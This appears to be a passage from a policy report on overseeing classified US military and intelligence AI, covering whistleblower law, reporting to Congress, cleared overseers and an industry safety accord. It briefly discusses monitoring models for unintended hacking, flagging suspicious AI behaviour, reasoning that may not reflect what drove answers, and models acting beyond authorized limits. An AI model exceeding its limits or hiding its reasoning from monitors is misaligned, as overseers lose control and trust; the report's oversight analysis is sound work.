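Since 2018 a separate law has banned retaliation against intelligence contractors' employees who make lawful reports, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives those employees no clear right to sue. Government employees can sometimes get more protection from the courts. In July 2026 an appeals court blocked the firing of 19 intelligence officers who had been assigned to diversity programs, partly because they had no chance to appeal, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). A lab's employee would not have the agency appeal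 rights at issue in that case.

The law also bars agencies from revoking someone's security clearance for making a lawful report. A person who suspects this has happened can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the decision. Courts rarely intervene, because in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court treated clearances as mainly a matter for the executive branch.

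A lab or agency could punish the engineer without changing her clearance. If the lab moved her to a commercial project, she would no longer need to know about the NSA's work and would lose her access to it. Managers could say they needed her elsewhere, and she would have no revocation to appeal. She would also lose access to the records that might prove her complaint.

Fear of retaliation can stop people from complaining. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted no more anonymous complaints to inspectors general. Good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's changes would deter whistleblowers (Newhouse 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). Hegseth presented his changes as protection for people whose careers suffered during investigations of baseless accusations. That does happen,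 but an engineer on a cleared team of 20 people may not report anything if she has to give her name.

### Going to the press

If the engineer gave a reporter classified details, prosecutors could charge her under the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison per count. The act has no exception for someone who reveals a crime, and judges generally don't let defendants argue that the public deserved to know.

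Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, mailed The Intercept one secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to more than five years in prison. Thomas Drake, the former NSA employee whose case prompted J. William Leonard's complaint about overclassification, cooperated with the Pentagon's inspector general before he contacted a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped them all the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

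Defenders of these penalties argue that employees, like judges, may not know what a secret would reveal to an enemy. This argument depends on the official reporting route working, because otherwise the law requires the engineer to stay silent about a crime.

### Two complaints that stalled

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, his likely opponent in the next election. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, 14 days after receiving it.

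Maguire did not forward the complaint within the required seven days. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern because a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson disagreed and told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, but did not disclose its contents. After a public dispute, the intelligence committees received it on September 25, about three weeks late.

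The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump fired Atkinson, who said he believed it was because he had handled the complaint as the law required. Congress later removed the requirement that an urgent concern involve an activity under the director's authority, but the concern must still involve an intelligence activity.

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, took much longer. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that an intelligence official had filed it in May 2025. The complaint alleged that, for political reasons, Gabbard had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime.

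In June 2025 the acting inspector general decided that the allegation about restricting the report did not appear credible and that she could not assess the other, so the seven-day deadline for forwarding a complaint never began. The whistleblower still wanted to inform Congress but needed instructions from the director, the subject of the complaint. The Gang of Eight began to receive access to the complaint only in early February 2026, more than eight months after the filing.

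The whistleblower's lawyer accused Gabbard of stonewalling. She denied it and said nobody had told her until December that she needed to provide instructions. Republican leaders of the intelligence committees accepted her account, while Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, did not. The complaint is classified, so the public can't judge the allegations, and the acting inspector general's doubts are a reason for caution. But the delay could have happened even if everyone acted honestly, because the law sets no clear deadline for the director's instructions.

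Gabbard's departure in June 2026 did not change that rule. The NSA engineer might need the new director's help to take her complaint to Congress, even if it concerned a project the director strongly supported.

Screening keeps weak complaints from taking up the committees' time and gives officials a chance to protect sources before a complaint goes to Congress. Both complaints also reached Congress eventually. But an illegal search program could do a lot of harm in eight months, and a complaint about an AI model may attract far less public attention than one about a president or a cabinet-level official.

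### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would bar AI companies from punishing employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of law, or a failure to address a substantial danger to public safety or national security. Workers who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to court. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

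No committee appears to have voted on the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would do little for classified disclosures. It protects lawful reports, but as introduced it does not create a way to report classified information or stop an agency from revoking a clearance. The engineer at the NSA would still have to go through the inspector general. An uncleared colleague would gain more, because he could safely tell a regulator that the lab was protecting its model weights poorly, even if the lab had broken no law.

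## What should agencies have to report to Congress about classified AI?

Few laws require agencies to tell Congress about their use of AI in particular. Agencies have to report intelligence activities and special access programs, and a committee can learn about a model that way, but mostly when officials judge it significant or put it in a restricted program. The rules written specifically for AI mainly require officials to report to other officials.

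### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, such as replacing humans in critical steps of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies had to list their "high-impact" systems every year, and their chief AI officers could waive the required safeguards. As Patel notes, the memorandum did not provide for publishing the lists. Staff who oversaw AI had to submit a yearly report to the head of their agency and release an unclassified version of it as far as was practical.

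On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He also rescinded "associated guidance," according to Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). That guidance very probably includes the framework, in which case agencies no longer have to keep the lists or follow the framework's rules on waivers. The White House budget office and an interagency committee on national security computer systems are to write new rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. It is unclear whether those rules will bring back the lists.

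Trump's memorandum prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance and requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it leaves accountability with the same agency heads and military commanders who decide to use the systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

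Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes a more favorable view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, but he still wants Congress to write the memorandum's safeguards into the defense and intelligence acts. His advice makes sense whatever one thinks of the safeguards, because any president can withdraw a memorandum as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

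### What the yearly acts require

Section 6603 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which included that year's intelligence act, requires the director of national intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models on classified systems (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The agencies' chief AI officer must also set standards for testing models, including their safety, fairness and lawfulness, in proportion to their risk.

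Section 6603 sets no deadline for the standards and requires no report to Congress. It also applies only to intelligence agencies, so it does not cover most of the Pentagon's work with labs.

Congress requires more reporting on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on these weapons, and it must report every year through 2029 on the lethal ones it approves and deploys. The 2026 act also appears to require notice when officials waive the directive's review by senior leaders. None of these requirements would cover a model that recommends targets to a human officer.

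The 2027 defense bill could add to these duties. The House version would create a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Even a purely internal program would help Congress, because it would create incident records that committees could demand.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would require the Pentagon to report on how it is preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts in many fields. Each regular report would have a classified annex on China's military AI, export controls and countermeasures, but the annex would not cover the failures of American models. The Pentagon would also have to assess whether to build its own artificial general intelligence in a central, highly secure project.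 It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom, and how often | If nothing is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum (rescinded) | AI oversight staff reported on their work. | Agency heads, yearly | Congress had no right to the report under the memorandum. |
| Section 6603 | Nobody has to report. | Nobody | Committees have to ask for the standards. |
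| Autonomous weapons report | The secretary of defense reports on approvals and deployments. | Defense committees, yearly through 2029 | There is no automatic penalty. |
| House incident program (not yet law) | The Pentagon would track AI incidents. | Summaries of the bill mention no report to Congress. | Committees would have to ask for the records. |
| Harrigan's amendment (not yet law) | The secretary of defense would report on preparations for advanced AI. | Armed services committees, after 180 days, again within another 180, then yearly | There is no automatic penalty. |

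The House passed its bill on July 22, 219 to 206. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version eight days earlier. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. If Congress does not finish the bill by January 3, 2027, both versions lapse.

### Warren's ten questions

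Two months after the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks, a member of the Senate committee that oversees it was still asking what the agreements contained. In a letter of July 6, Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, put ten questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked for answers by July 20, unclassified where practicable. She wanted to know:

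- the full terms of all eight agreements, including changes proposed in negotiations, and whether any company got terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic
- how the Pentagon chose the companies, especially Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether officials had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives
- which other companies had failed to reach agreements, and whether more talks were planned
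- what safeguards the agreements contain on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and whether they allow incidental surveillance
- whether the Pentagon uses AI without human oversight or to select targets, and how it checks the results
- whether it uses AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, including location data bought from companies
- how it compares models and chooses one for a task

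Warren also asked whether the Pentagon planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons. Trump's memorandum had ordered an update a month earlier.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon answered. Even if it did, it did not publish the agreements, since The Intercept was still waiting for most of them in September. Warren wrote that earlier requests from Congress, including her March letter, had produced no details beyond the standard of "lawful operational use."

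Warren is a critic of the administration, and the committee's leaders may have received classified briefings that she did not. But she mostly asked about contract terms, selection and testing, which officials could have described without naming a target or an intelligence source. A single senator's letter has no legal force, and no existing report would have given her the text of the agreements.

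### What reformers want agencies to report

Ashley Deeks wants one law to govern high-risk AI in national security. The law would restrict some uses, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and require reports similar to those on covert action and risky cyber operations. Officials would have to notify Congress of certain decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities.

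Patel doubts that these reporting models fit AI well. A president decides to send troops on a particular day, while a system that supports battlefield command may run constantly and produce thousands of recommendations. Congress would therefore have to specify which events agencies must report.

A new contract is one event that agencies should have to report. In *The Business of Military AI*, the Brennan Center's Toh and Ayoub (2026) recommend that agencies publish unclassified summaries of high-impact systems with links to the related purchasing records. Those records are incomplete, because public databases leave out classified contracts and the Pentagon removed some surveillance contracts from them in 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon also makes about half of its "other transaction" agreements with groups of companies, and does not always disclose every member or how they divide the money.

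Agencies can also easily report the date of a waiver. Toh and Ayoub would let officials waive safeguards only for specific and serious national security concerns, for at most a year, and with a plan for making the system comply. They also support the AWARE Act, Senator Peter Welch's bill to require the Pentagon to submit annual assessments of AI risks.

Incidents are harder to define, but legislators would probably learn more from them. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. The figures are old and newer models may do much better, but a committee would need figures like these to judge a targeting system.

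Forethought would go further and require agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, with the logs designated as federal records. Officials can't lawfully destroy federal records without the National Archives' approval, so investigators could still study a failure years later. The logs would also be valuable to spies, so agencies would need to protect them as securely as the operations they describe.

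Forethought also suggests software that automatically flags suspicious AI behavior to a court or congressional committee. Such software could produce too many flags for them to review on their own. The Pentagon says its staff wrote tens of millions of prompts in five months, mostly on ordinary work. If the software flagged one in a thousand of 20 million prompts, overseers would have 20,000 flags to read. Cleared reviewers would have to sort the flags before any reached Congress, and someone would have to make sure the agency could not quietly adjust the software to flag less.

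Both groups want a larger role for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Toh and Ayoub want the leaders of the armed services committees to ask it to review how the Pentagon protects privacy and civil rights when it uses AI. Forethought wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit national security AI. The GAO also needs better access to information, both inside and outside special access programs. It can sue agencies for most records, but not for records on activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

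### An illustrative statute

The following sketch is only an illustration and does not describe an existing bill. It combines the more practical parts of these proposals.

| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency puts a frontier model on a classified network, changes the contract terms on its use, waives a required test or safeguard, or has a serious incident. |
| Serious incident | Civilians or friendly troops die in a strike for which a model helped choose the target, officials use a model to search Americans' data illegally, or a model acts outside its authorized limits. |
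| Content | The agency describes the model's purpose, cost, permitted uses and test results, and explains any waiver. |
| Deadline | Notice is due 30 days after a new deployment or contract change, seven days after a waiver and 48 hours after an agency learns of an incident. A full account of an incident follows within 60 days. |
| Recipients | All members of the responsible defense or intelligence committees, their cleared staff and the GAO receive the report. Both sets of committees receive reports from agencies that they share, such as the NSA. |
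| Unclassified summary | Each year the agency publishes how many models it uses, who supplies them, their general purposes, and the number of waivers and incidents. |
| Penalty | Until an overdue report arrives, the office responsible can't buy new models and its senior officials can't travel at public expense. The president may exempt urgent operations in writing. |

The 48-hour deadline comes from the existing law on sensitive military cyber operations. The penalty has a precedent in the Senate's 2027 defense bill, which limits some officials' travel until they meet the bill's requirements, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

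If officers used a model to choose a target and civilians died, the agency would have to report the deaths to the committees, even if everyone believed that a human had made the mistake. The agency would not first have to decide whether the model caused the deaths. This rule would have covered the strike on the Iranian school if Maven had helped select the target.

A committee cannot penalize an agency for missing a report if the committee does not know the report is due. The GAO would therefore compare each agency's reports with its payments to labs and cloud providers. The GAO could still miss a model that another contractor had built into a weapon, so contractors would have to name the models in the systems they deliver.

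### Leaks, delay, paperwork and presidential power

The risk of leaks depends on how detailed the reports are. A hostile army that learned how accurate Maven is in snow, for example, would know when to move its tanks. An agency could put such figures in an annex restricted to fewer readers. A real drawback is that a spy who obtained the whole set of reports would still learn which models the United States relies on.

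The illustrative statute would cause little direct delay because agencies would report after they acted. Officials might still hesitate to try a new model if they had to explain every failure, and writing reports would take time from their other work. Forethought accepts that some of its proposals could slow adoption, and takes this seriously because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

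A more convincing objection is that nobody would read the reports. Congress let the requirement for annual reports on special access programs end, and most House members have not read the classified part of an intelligence bill. Patel asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate information about AI systems even if they had it. Toh and Ayoub suggest a science and technology hub for Congress, which abolished its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A few short reports tied to specific events would also be easier to follow than a long annual one, but even these might achieve little without technical staff.

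A president may also claim constitutional control over national security secrets. Presidents of both parties have signed reporting laws while reserving a right to withhold information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court tied control of classified information to the president's role as commander in chief, but allowed for cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise." Congress has its own constitutional powers to fund and regulate the armed forces.

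Courts have rarely settled how far those powers reach, so a penalty that restricts funding is more practical than one that depends on a lawsuit. Reports on contracts, waivers and completed strikes would be easier to defend than Forethought's automatic flags, which could let legislators see operations while commanders were still directing them.

### What the new majorities can compel

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and hold 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracting under Trump, according to Legal 500. From January 2027 their committees can subpoena the eight agreements, test results and any records of incidents, and summon officials and lab executives to closed hearings. Without a new law, their committee leaders can also ask the GAO for audits.

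Enforcing a subpoena against the administration would be slow. Either chamber can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and would be unlikely to charge someone who had followed the president's orders. The House can sue instead, but that can also be slow. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and waited more than two years for his testimony.

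Labs may be more willing to cooperate, but the White House has ordered contractors to follow its instructions when Congress asks them for information. In a similar dispute in 1976, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had requested help with national security wiretaps. The company was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. An appeals court declined to give either Congress or the executive branch complete control and pushed them to negotiate, and they eventually settled. A dispute over a lab's classified contract could well end in a similar compromise, with cleared staff reading some of the documents.

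The Democrats also have to decide which committees will do this work. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs oppose a select House panel on AI because it would take part of their jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported Deeks's idea of a joint committee, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

The majorities have more leverage through funding than through holding officials in contempt. Either chamber can refuse to fund classified AI until the Pentagon produces the agreements, though that could delay the rest of the defense budget. A permanent reporting law would be harder to pass because Trump could veto it. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need in each chamber to override him, so they would probably have to attach the law to a defense bill he wanted to sign.

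## Could independent overseers with clearances check classified AI work?

Even under a strict reporting law, agencies would still be describing their own AI systems. A cleared overseer, a person or body outside a program's chain of command who is allowed to see its secrets, could check whether those descriptions are true.

An overseer needs access to a program's records, staff and models, and enough expertise to understand them. It also needs independence from the people it checks and some way to get its findings acted on. Access is the hardest of these to guarantee, because the executive branch decides who gets a clearance and who has a need to know. An agency that dislikes an overseer's questions may be able to withhold the information needed to answer them.

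### What *Egan* decided

The Navy denied Thomas Egan a security clearance, so he lost his job as a laborer at a base that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. He had convictions for assault and a gun offense, and had left two earlier convictions off his job application. He appealed his dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such appeals from federal employees.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. A clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that an "outside nonexpert body" could not reasonably second-guess it.

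Blackmun also wrote that the president's authority over classified information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant." Government lawyers have relied on that passage to argue that Congress cannot decide who sees secrets.

The ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* does not go that far, because the Court was interpreting a civil service law and no law had told the Navy to share secrets with anyone. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the existing law already protected sensitive information while giving employees a hearing. Blackmun's majority opinion left room for Congress to legislate more specifically, but the Court did not decide what would happen if a president refused to obey such a law.

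*Egan* also left open whether people can sue if officials revoke their clearances for an unconstitutional reason, such as to punish criticism. Later in 1988 the Court allowed constitutional claims by a CIA employee dismissed after disclosing that he was gay, but that case concerned his dismissal, not a clearance. In 2025 trial judges blocked President Trump's orders against several law firms, which had included suspending their lawyers' clearances.

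Congress can therefore probably create an AI overseer and order agencies to give it access. It should still expect disputes over particular people and documents, and courts may be reluctant to resolve them.

### The nuclear safety board

For decades the Energy Department and its predecessors judged the safety of their own nuclear weapons plants, often in secret. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) as an outside check. The board is probably the closest American model for an AI overseer, because it sends cleared engineers into secret facilities to examine a dangerous technology. It has seats for five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

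The board cannot order the department to do anything. Its influence comes from a public exchange:

1. The board gives the energy secretary a draft recommendation to comment on, then publishes the final version without any classified details.
2. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it publicly, in whole or in part.
3. If the secretary accepts it, the department must write a plan for carrying it out. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat the recommendation, and the secretary must explain the final decision to Congress.

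According to The Spokesman-Review, a secretary can reject a recommendation from the board because of its cost, and the board's advice can delay projects and reduce contractors' bonuses.

The board's recommendations can lead to safety improvements. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the main plutonium building at Los Alamos National Laboratory could expose people nearby to more than 100 times the radiation dose in the department's guideline. The secretary accepted the board's recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened the building.

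The board is now much weaker. Patricia Lee has been its only member since October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Congress contributed to the shortage by barring most members from staying on after their terms end, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an article on a campaign site, so the secretary has no new ones to accept or reject.

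The safety board's staff still do useful work. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that they continued to evaluate the Los Alamos plutonium building. According to Lee's April 2026 letter to the energy secretary, the board also kept watching contractors handle nuclear material during a government shutdown that sent home most of the federal employees who supervise the weapons plants.

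But the department has also begun to refuse the board information. In January 2026 the board complained only of delays, according to Lee's July 2026 report to Congress. By the summer, Lee was telling Congress that the department had denied the board unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, and operational databases (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). The department signed a memorandum in 2022 that was supposed to settle such disputes, but the board says the department is not honoring it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026).

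This is the board's account, and some of its requests may have been broader than its work required. The law lets the department refuse information to people who lack a clearance or do not need it for their duties, so the department under review helps decide what its reviewers need.

Even an accepted recommendation may not change much. Lee's January *Report to Congress* criticized the department for still not delivering what it had promised in response to a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety rules.

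### The surveillance court's outside advisers

An AI overseer could have more power than the nuclear board. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for example, can refuse the government permission to spy. Congress created the court in 1978, and the chief justice chooses its 11 members from among federal judges, who have life tenure. They usually hear only from the government, because targets who knew about the surveillance could evade it.

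In 2015 Congress told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers eligible to see classified information. Judges normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. An adviser may be an expert in privacy, intelligence or communications technology, and can argue against the government without revealing its secrets to the surveillance target.

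In 2018 three advisers helped the court examine how the FBI searched intercepted messages for information about Americans. The court ruled that the FBI's procedures were inadequate, partly because they did not require it to record which searches concerned Americans. An appeals court agreed about the record-keeping, and the FBI changed its rules.

The court did much worse when nobody challenged the government's facts. In 2016 and 2017 it approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. No outside adviser had taken part, but one who saw only the applications might have missed the errors too. The inspector general found them by comparing the applications with the FBI's files.

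### Britain's judges and Canada's reviewers

In Britain a minister and a judge must normally both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. The judge works for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office also inspects the spy agencies after they have used their powers. The prime minister appoints the commissioner but normally cannot remove one without a vote of both houses of Parliament. A panel of scientists and engineers advises the office on technology, so the judges do not need to be technical experts.

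In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had been storing intercepted data unlawfully. He told MI5 that he would need more assurance than usual before his office approved further warrants, which gave the agency a strong reason to fix its systems. But people inside MI5 had known about the problem for years before telling him. During those years, judges approved warrants based on assurances that were wrong.

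Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, can review national security work in any federal department, including the military, and can demand any record except cabinet secrets. It could therefore still review an AI system that moved from an intelligence agency to the army, though it cannot block the work it reviews.

In one early review, the Canadian agency looked at how the country's electronic spy agency had revealed Canadians' identities to other departments. It found that about 28% of the requests it examined lacked enough justification, although the spy agency had approved nearly all of them. The reviewers have also complained that the spy agency did not let them search its systems directly, so they had to rely on its employees to find and hand over the relevant files.

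| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Force of its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | It has a broad legal right to records and sites, but the department can contest its need to know. | Its members must be nuclear safety experts. | The president appoints members from both parties. | The energy secretary must answer publicly. |
| Surveillance court | Judges see what the government files, and advisers see what the judges and security rules allow. | Judges know the law and can appoint technical advisers. | The judges have life tenure. | Its orders bind the government. |
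| British commissioner | Agencies must provide the information the office needs. | Judges can consult a technical panel. | Parliament normally has to approve removal. | Judges can refuse a warrant. |
| Canadian agency | It can demand any record except cabinet secrets. | Specialist staff support the members. | The government appoints members after consulting other parties. | It can only recommend changes. |

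The American and British judges were misled even though they had the power to say no. This is a strong reason for overseers of AI to run their own tests, because an agency may sincerely believe its model is more accurate than it is.

### Four designs for AI

Oversight could start with a lab's own board. The Pentagon could require, as a condition of classified contracts, that at least two independent directors have clearances and a need to know what the model is for and how often it fails. The government already clears outside directors for companies with foreign owners.

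Such a committee could urge the full board to drop a contract without telling it why. But the committee would still serve a company that profits from the work, and it would see only as much of the agency's conduct as the agency allowed. It would therefore be likely to miss misuse of the model by the agency, even though it could readily discover that the lab had delivered a poor model.

Outside evaluators with security clearances could test the version of a model that an agency uses, with the agency's data and instructions. If the model made mistakes only on classified satellite photographs, the evaluators could measure the error rate, give the technical details to the lab's cleared engineers, and report the rate to Congress.

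Like a lab, an evaluation firm would need a sponsor for its facility clearance. If the sponsor could also end the arrangement, the firm might soften its findings. The contract should therefore guarantee that the evaluators can communicate directly with a congressional committee, and require the sponsor to explain to the committee any loss of the evaluators' access.

The NSA already does some of this work. It has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models and wants access to "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Few organizations know more about hacking or have less trouble with clearances, but the NSA also uses Anthropic's Mythos, so it cannot independently judge its own use.

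A review board created by statute could check agencies as well as labs. The statute could copy the nuclear board's best feature by requiring the secretary of war or an intelligence chief to accept or reject each recommendation publicly, with any secret details in an annex. The board should cover all classified uses of frontier models, since a focus on terrorism like the PCLOB's would leave out most of them. Members should serve until their successors take office, so that a president could not disable the board by leaving seats empty.

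Congress would have to decide which branch to put the board in. After the *Slaughter* ruling, a president might be able to remove the members of an executive board at will, even if the board only gave advice. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by placing the board in the legislative branch, like the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. But such a board could not block a deployment, because the Constitution does not let legislative officials carry out the law.

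If the government led its own frontier AI project, a multi-party board could share control of it from the start. Forethought wants someone to draft a plan for this now, because officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists. Its suggestions include governance boards that represent several groups, mandatory external audits, oversight methods that work under classification, and an expiry date for the project's authority. The plan would also guarantee access to the project's technology so that no single company controls all of it.

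Legislators on that board probably could not hold a veto. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress who could overrule the authority running Washington's airports. The expiry date would be a stronger protection, because a president who wanted to continue the project would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law.

A statutory board with its own evaluators comes closest to meeting all four needs. The cleared board committee would be much quicker to set up, because the Pentagon could write it into its next contract.

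### Does the White House Accord reach classified work?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
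2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

None of these commitments mentions classified work. The first layer covers a company's models "during training and deployment," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Read literally, that wording could cover a model deployed on a Top Secret network.

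In practice, a company cannot promise to monitor activity it has no access to. Anthropic does not receive the risk scores that Claude Gov records for prompts, and an auditor it hired would have no more access than Anthropic does. In the accord, the government does not promise to give auditors or directors security clearances, or to show them anything.

The milestones announced on December 3 do not fill this gap. Besides hiring auditors and forming internal teams, the companies agreed to announce a process for their internal controls by December 31 and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, according to CNA. A company could meet every deadline even if its auditor and board committee had no clearances. If vetting took 18 months, as it did for Anthropic, an uncleared auditing firm hired in December 2026 would not be ready to check classified work until mid-2028.

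The accord affects classified work indirectly. A lab often trains one model for many customers, so an audit that finds a dangerous flaw before release also protects military users. Such an audit would not find a flaw that appears only after an agency retrains the model or connects it to classified data.

Four of the six signatories also have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, if xAI counts through its parent company, SpaceX. The other four companies that Edwards lists did not sign the accord.

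Even for ordinary commercial models, much of the oversight depends on goodwill. The accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding." He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise," according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

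Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as "a start," Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That seems fair, since the signatories accepted that outsiders should check their controls. Congress could build on this through the FRONTIER Act, a bill before it that Crowell & Moring note contains many of the same principles, including independent evaluation. For the bill to cover classified work, lawmakers would have to require agencies to clear the evaluators and give them access.

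### Objections

Overseers may grow too close to the people they check. Few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for a lab or hope to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules. California has passed laws to validate AI auditors, but a state cannot grant the security clearances they would need to check classified work.

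The best protection against capture is to stop labs and agencies from choosing and paying their own examiners. Congress could fund the examiners instead and bar them from working for a lab for a few years afterward. It could also assign someone to argue the other side, as the surveillance court's advisers do, because disagreeing takes less courage when it is part of the job.

A president could also revoke the clearance of an overseer whose scrutiny was unwelcome, and under *Egan* a court might refuse to examine the reasons. Congress cannot remove this risk entirely, but it could reduce it by giving board members access by virtue of their office, as judges and legislators have, and by requiring the president to send Congress written reasons before ending that access. If several people had seen the same test results, the others could still report them after one lost access.

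The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Labs pay far more than the government, clearances take a long time, and the rules exclude most foreign researchers. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. One team of perhaps 30 cleared evaluators, shared by the review board, the GAO and the congressional committees, would be more realistic than a separate staff for each.

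Auditing software could help such a team. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search. It would like to see auditing tools adapted for classified settings. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so evaluators would also need to test the model's behavior.

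Finally, a weak overseer may be worse than none if people trust a program because someone has supposedly checked it. The British judges' signatures made MI5's warrants look lawful while the agency was mishandling the data. The public could similarly trust an AI lab because its auditor reports no problems, even if the auditor has never seen the lab's military work.

An overseer can reduce this risk by publishing the limits of its knowledge. The nuclear safety board must tell Congress every six months which of its written requests for information the energy secretary has denied. An AI auditor could likewise disclose how many of a lab's deployments it could not examine, without naming them.
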